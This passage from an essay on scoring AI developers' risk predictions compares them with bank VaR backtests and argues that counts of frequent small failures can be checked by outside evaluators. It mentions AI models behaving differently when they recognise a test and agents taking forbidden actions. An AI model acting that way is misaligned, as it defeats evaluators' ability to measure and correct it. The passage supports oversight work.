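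AI systems also change faster than they can build up a track record. The Basel backtest needs 250 trading days, and a developer may replace its leading model sooner than that. Some AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem weather forecasters don't have with the atmosphere.

Developers could still score predictions about smaller, more frequent failures. If a company predicts that its agents will take a forbidden action in one of every 10,000 tasks, it should expect about 100 in a million tasks. If the failures are independent, chance would rarely push the count outside 80 to 120, so a count of 300 would show that the prediction was wrong. An outside evaluator would need access to the records to check that the company hadn't missed or reclassified any failures. Even a perfect score on such predictions would not prove that the risk of a catastrophe was low,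 just as counts of VaR exceedances could not show which banks would fail in 2008.
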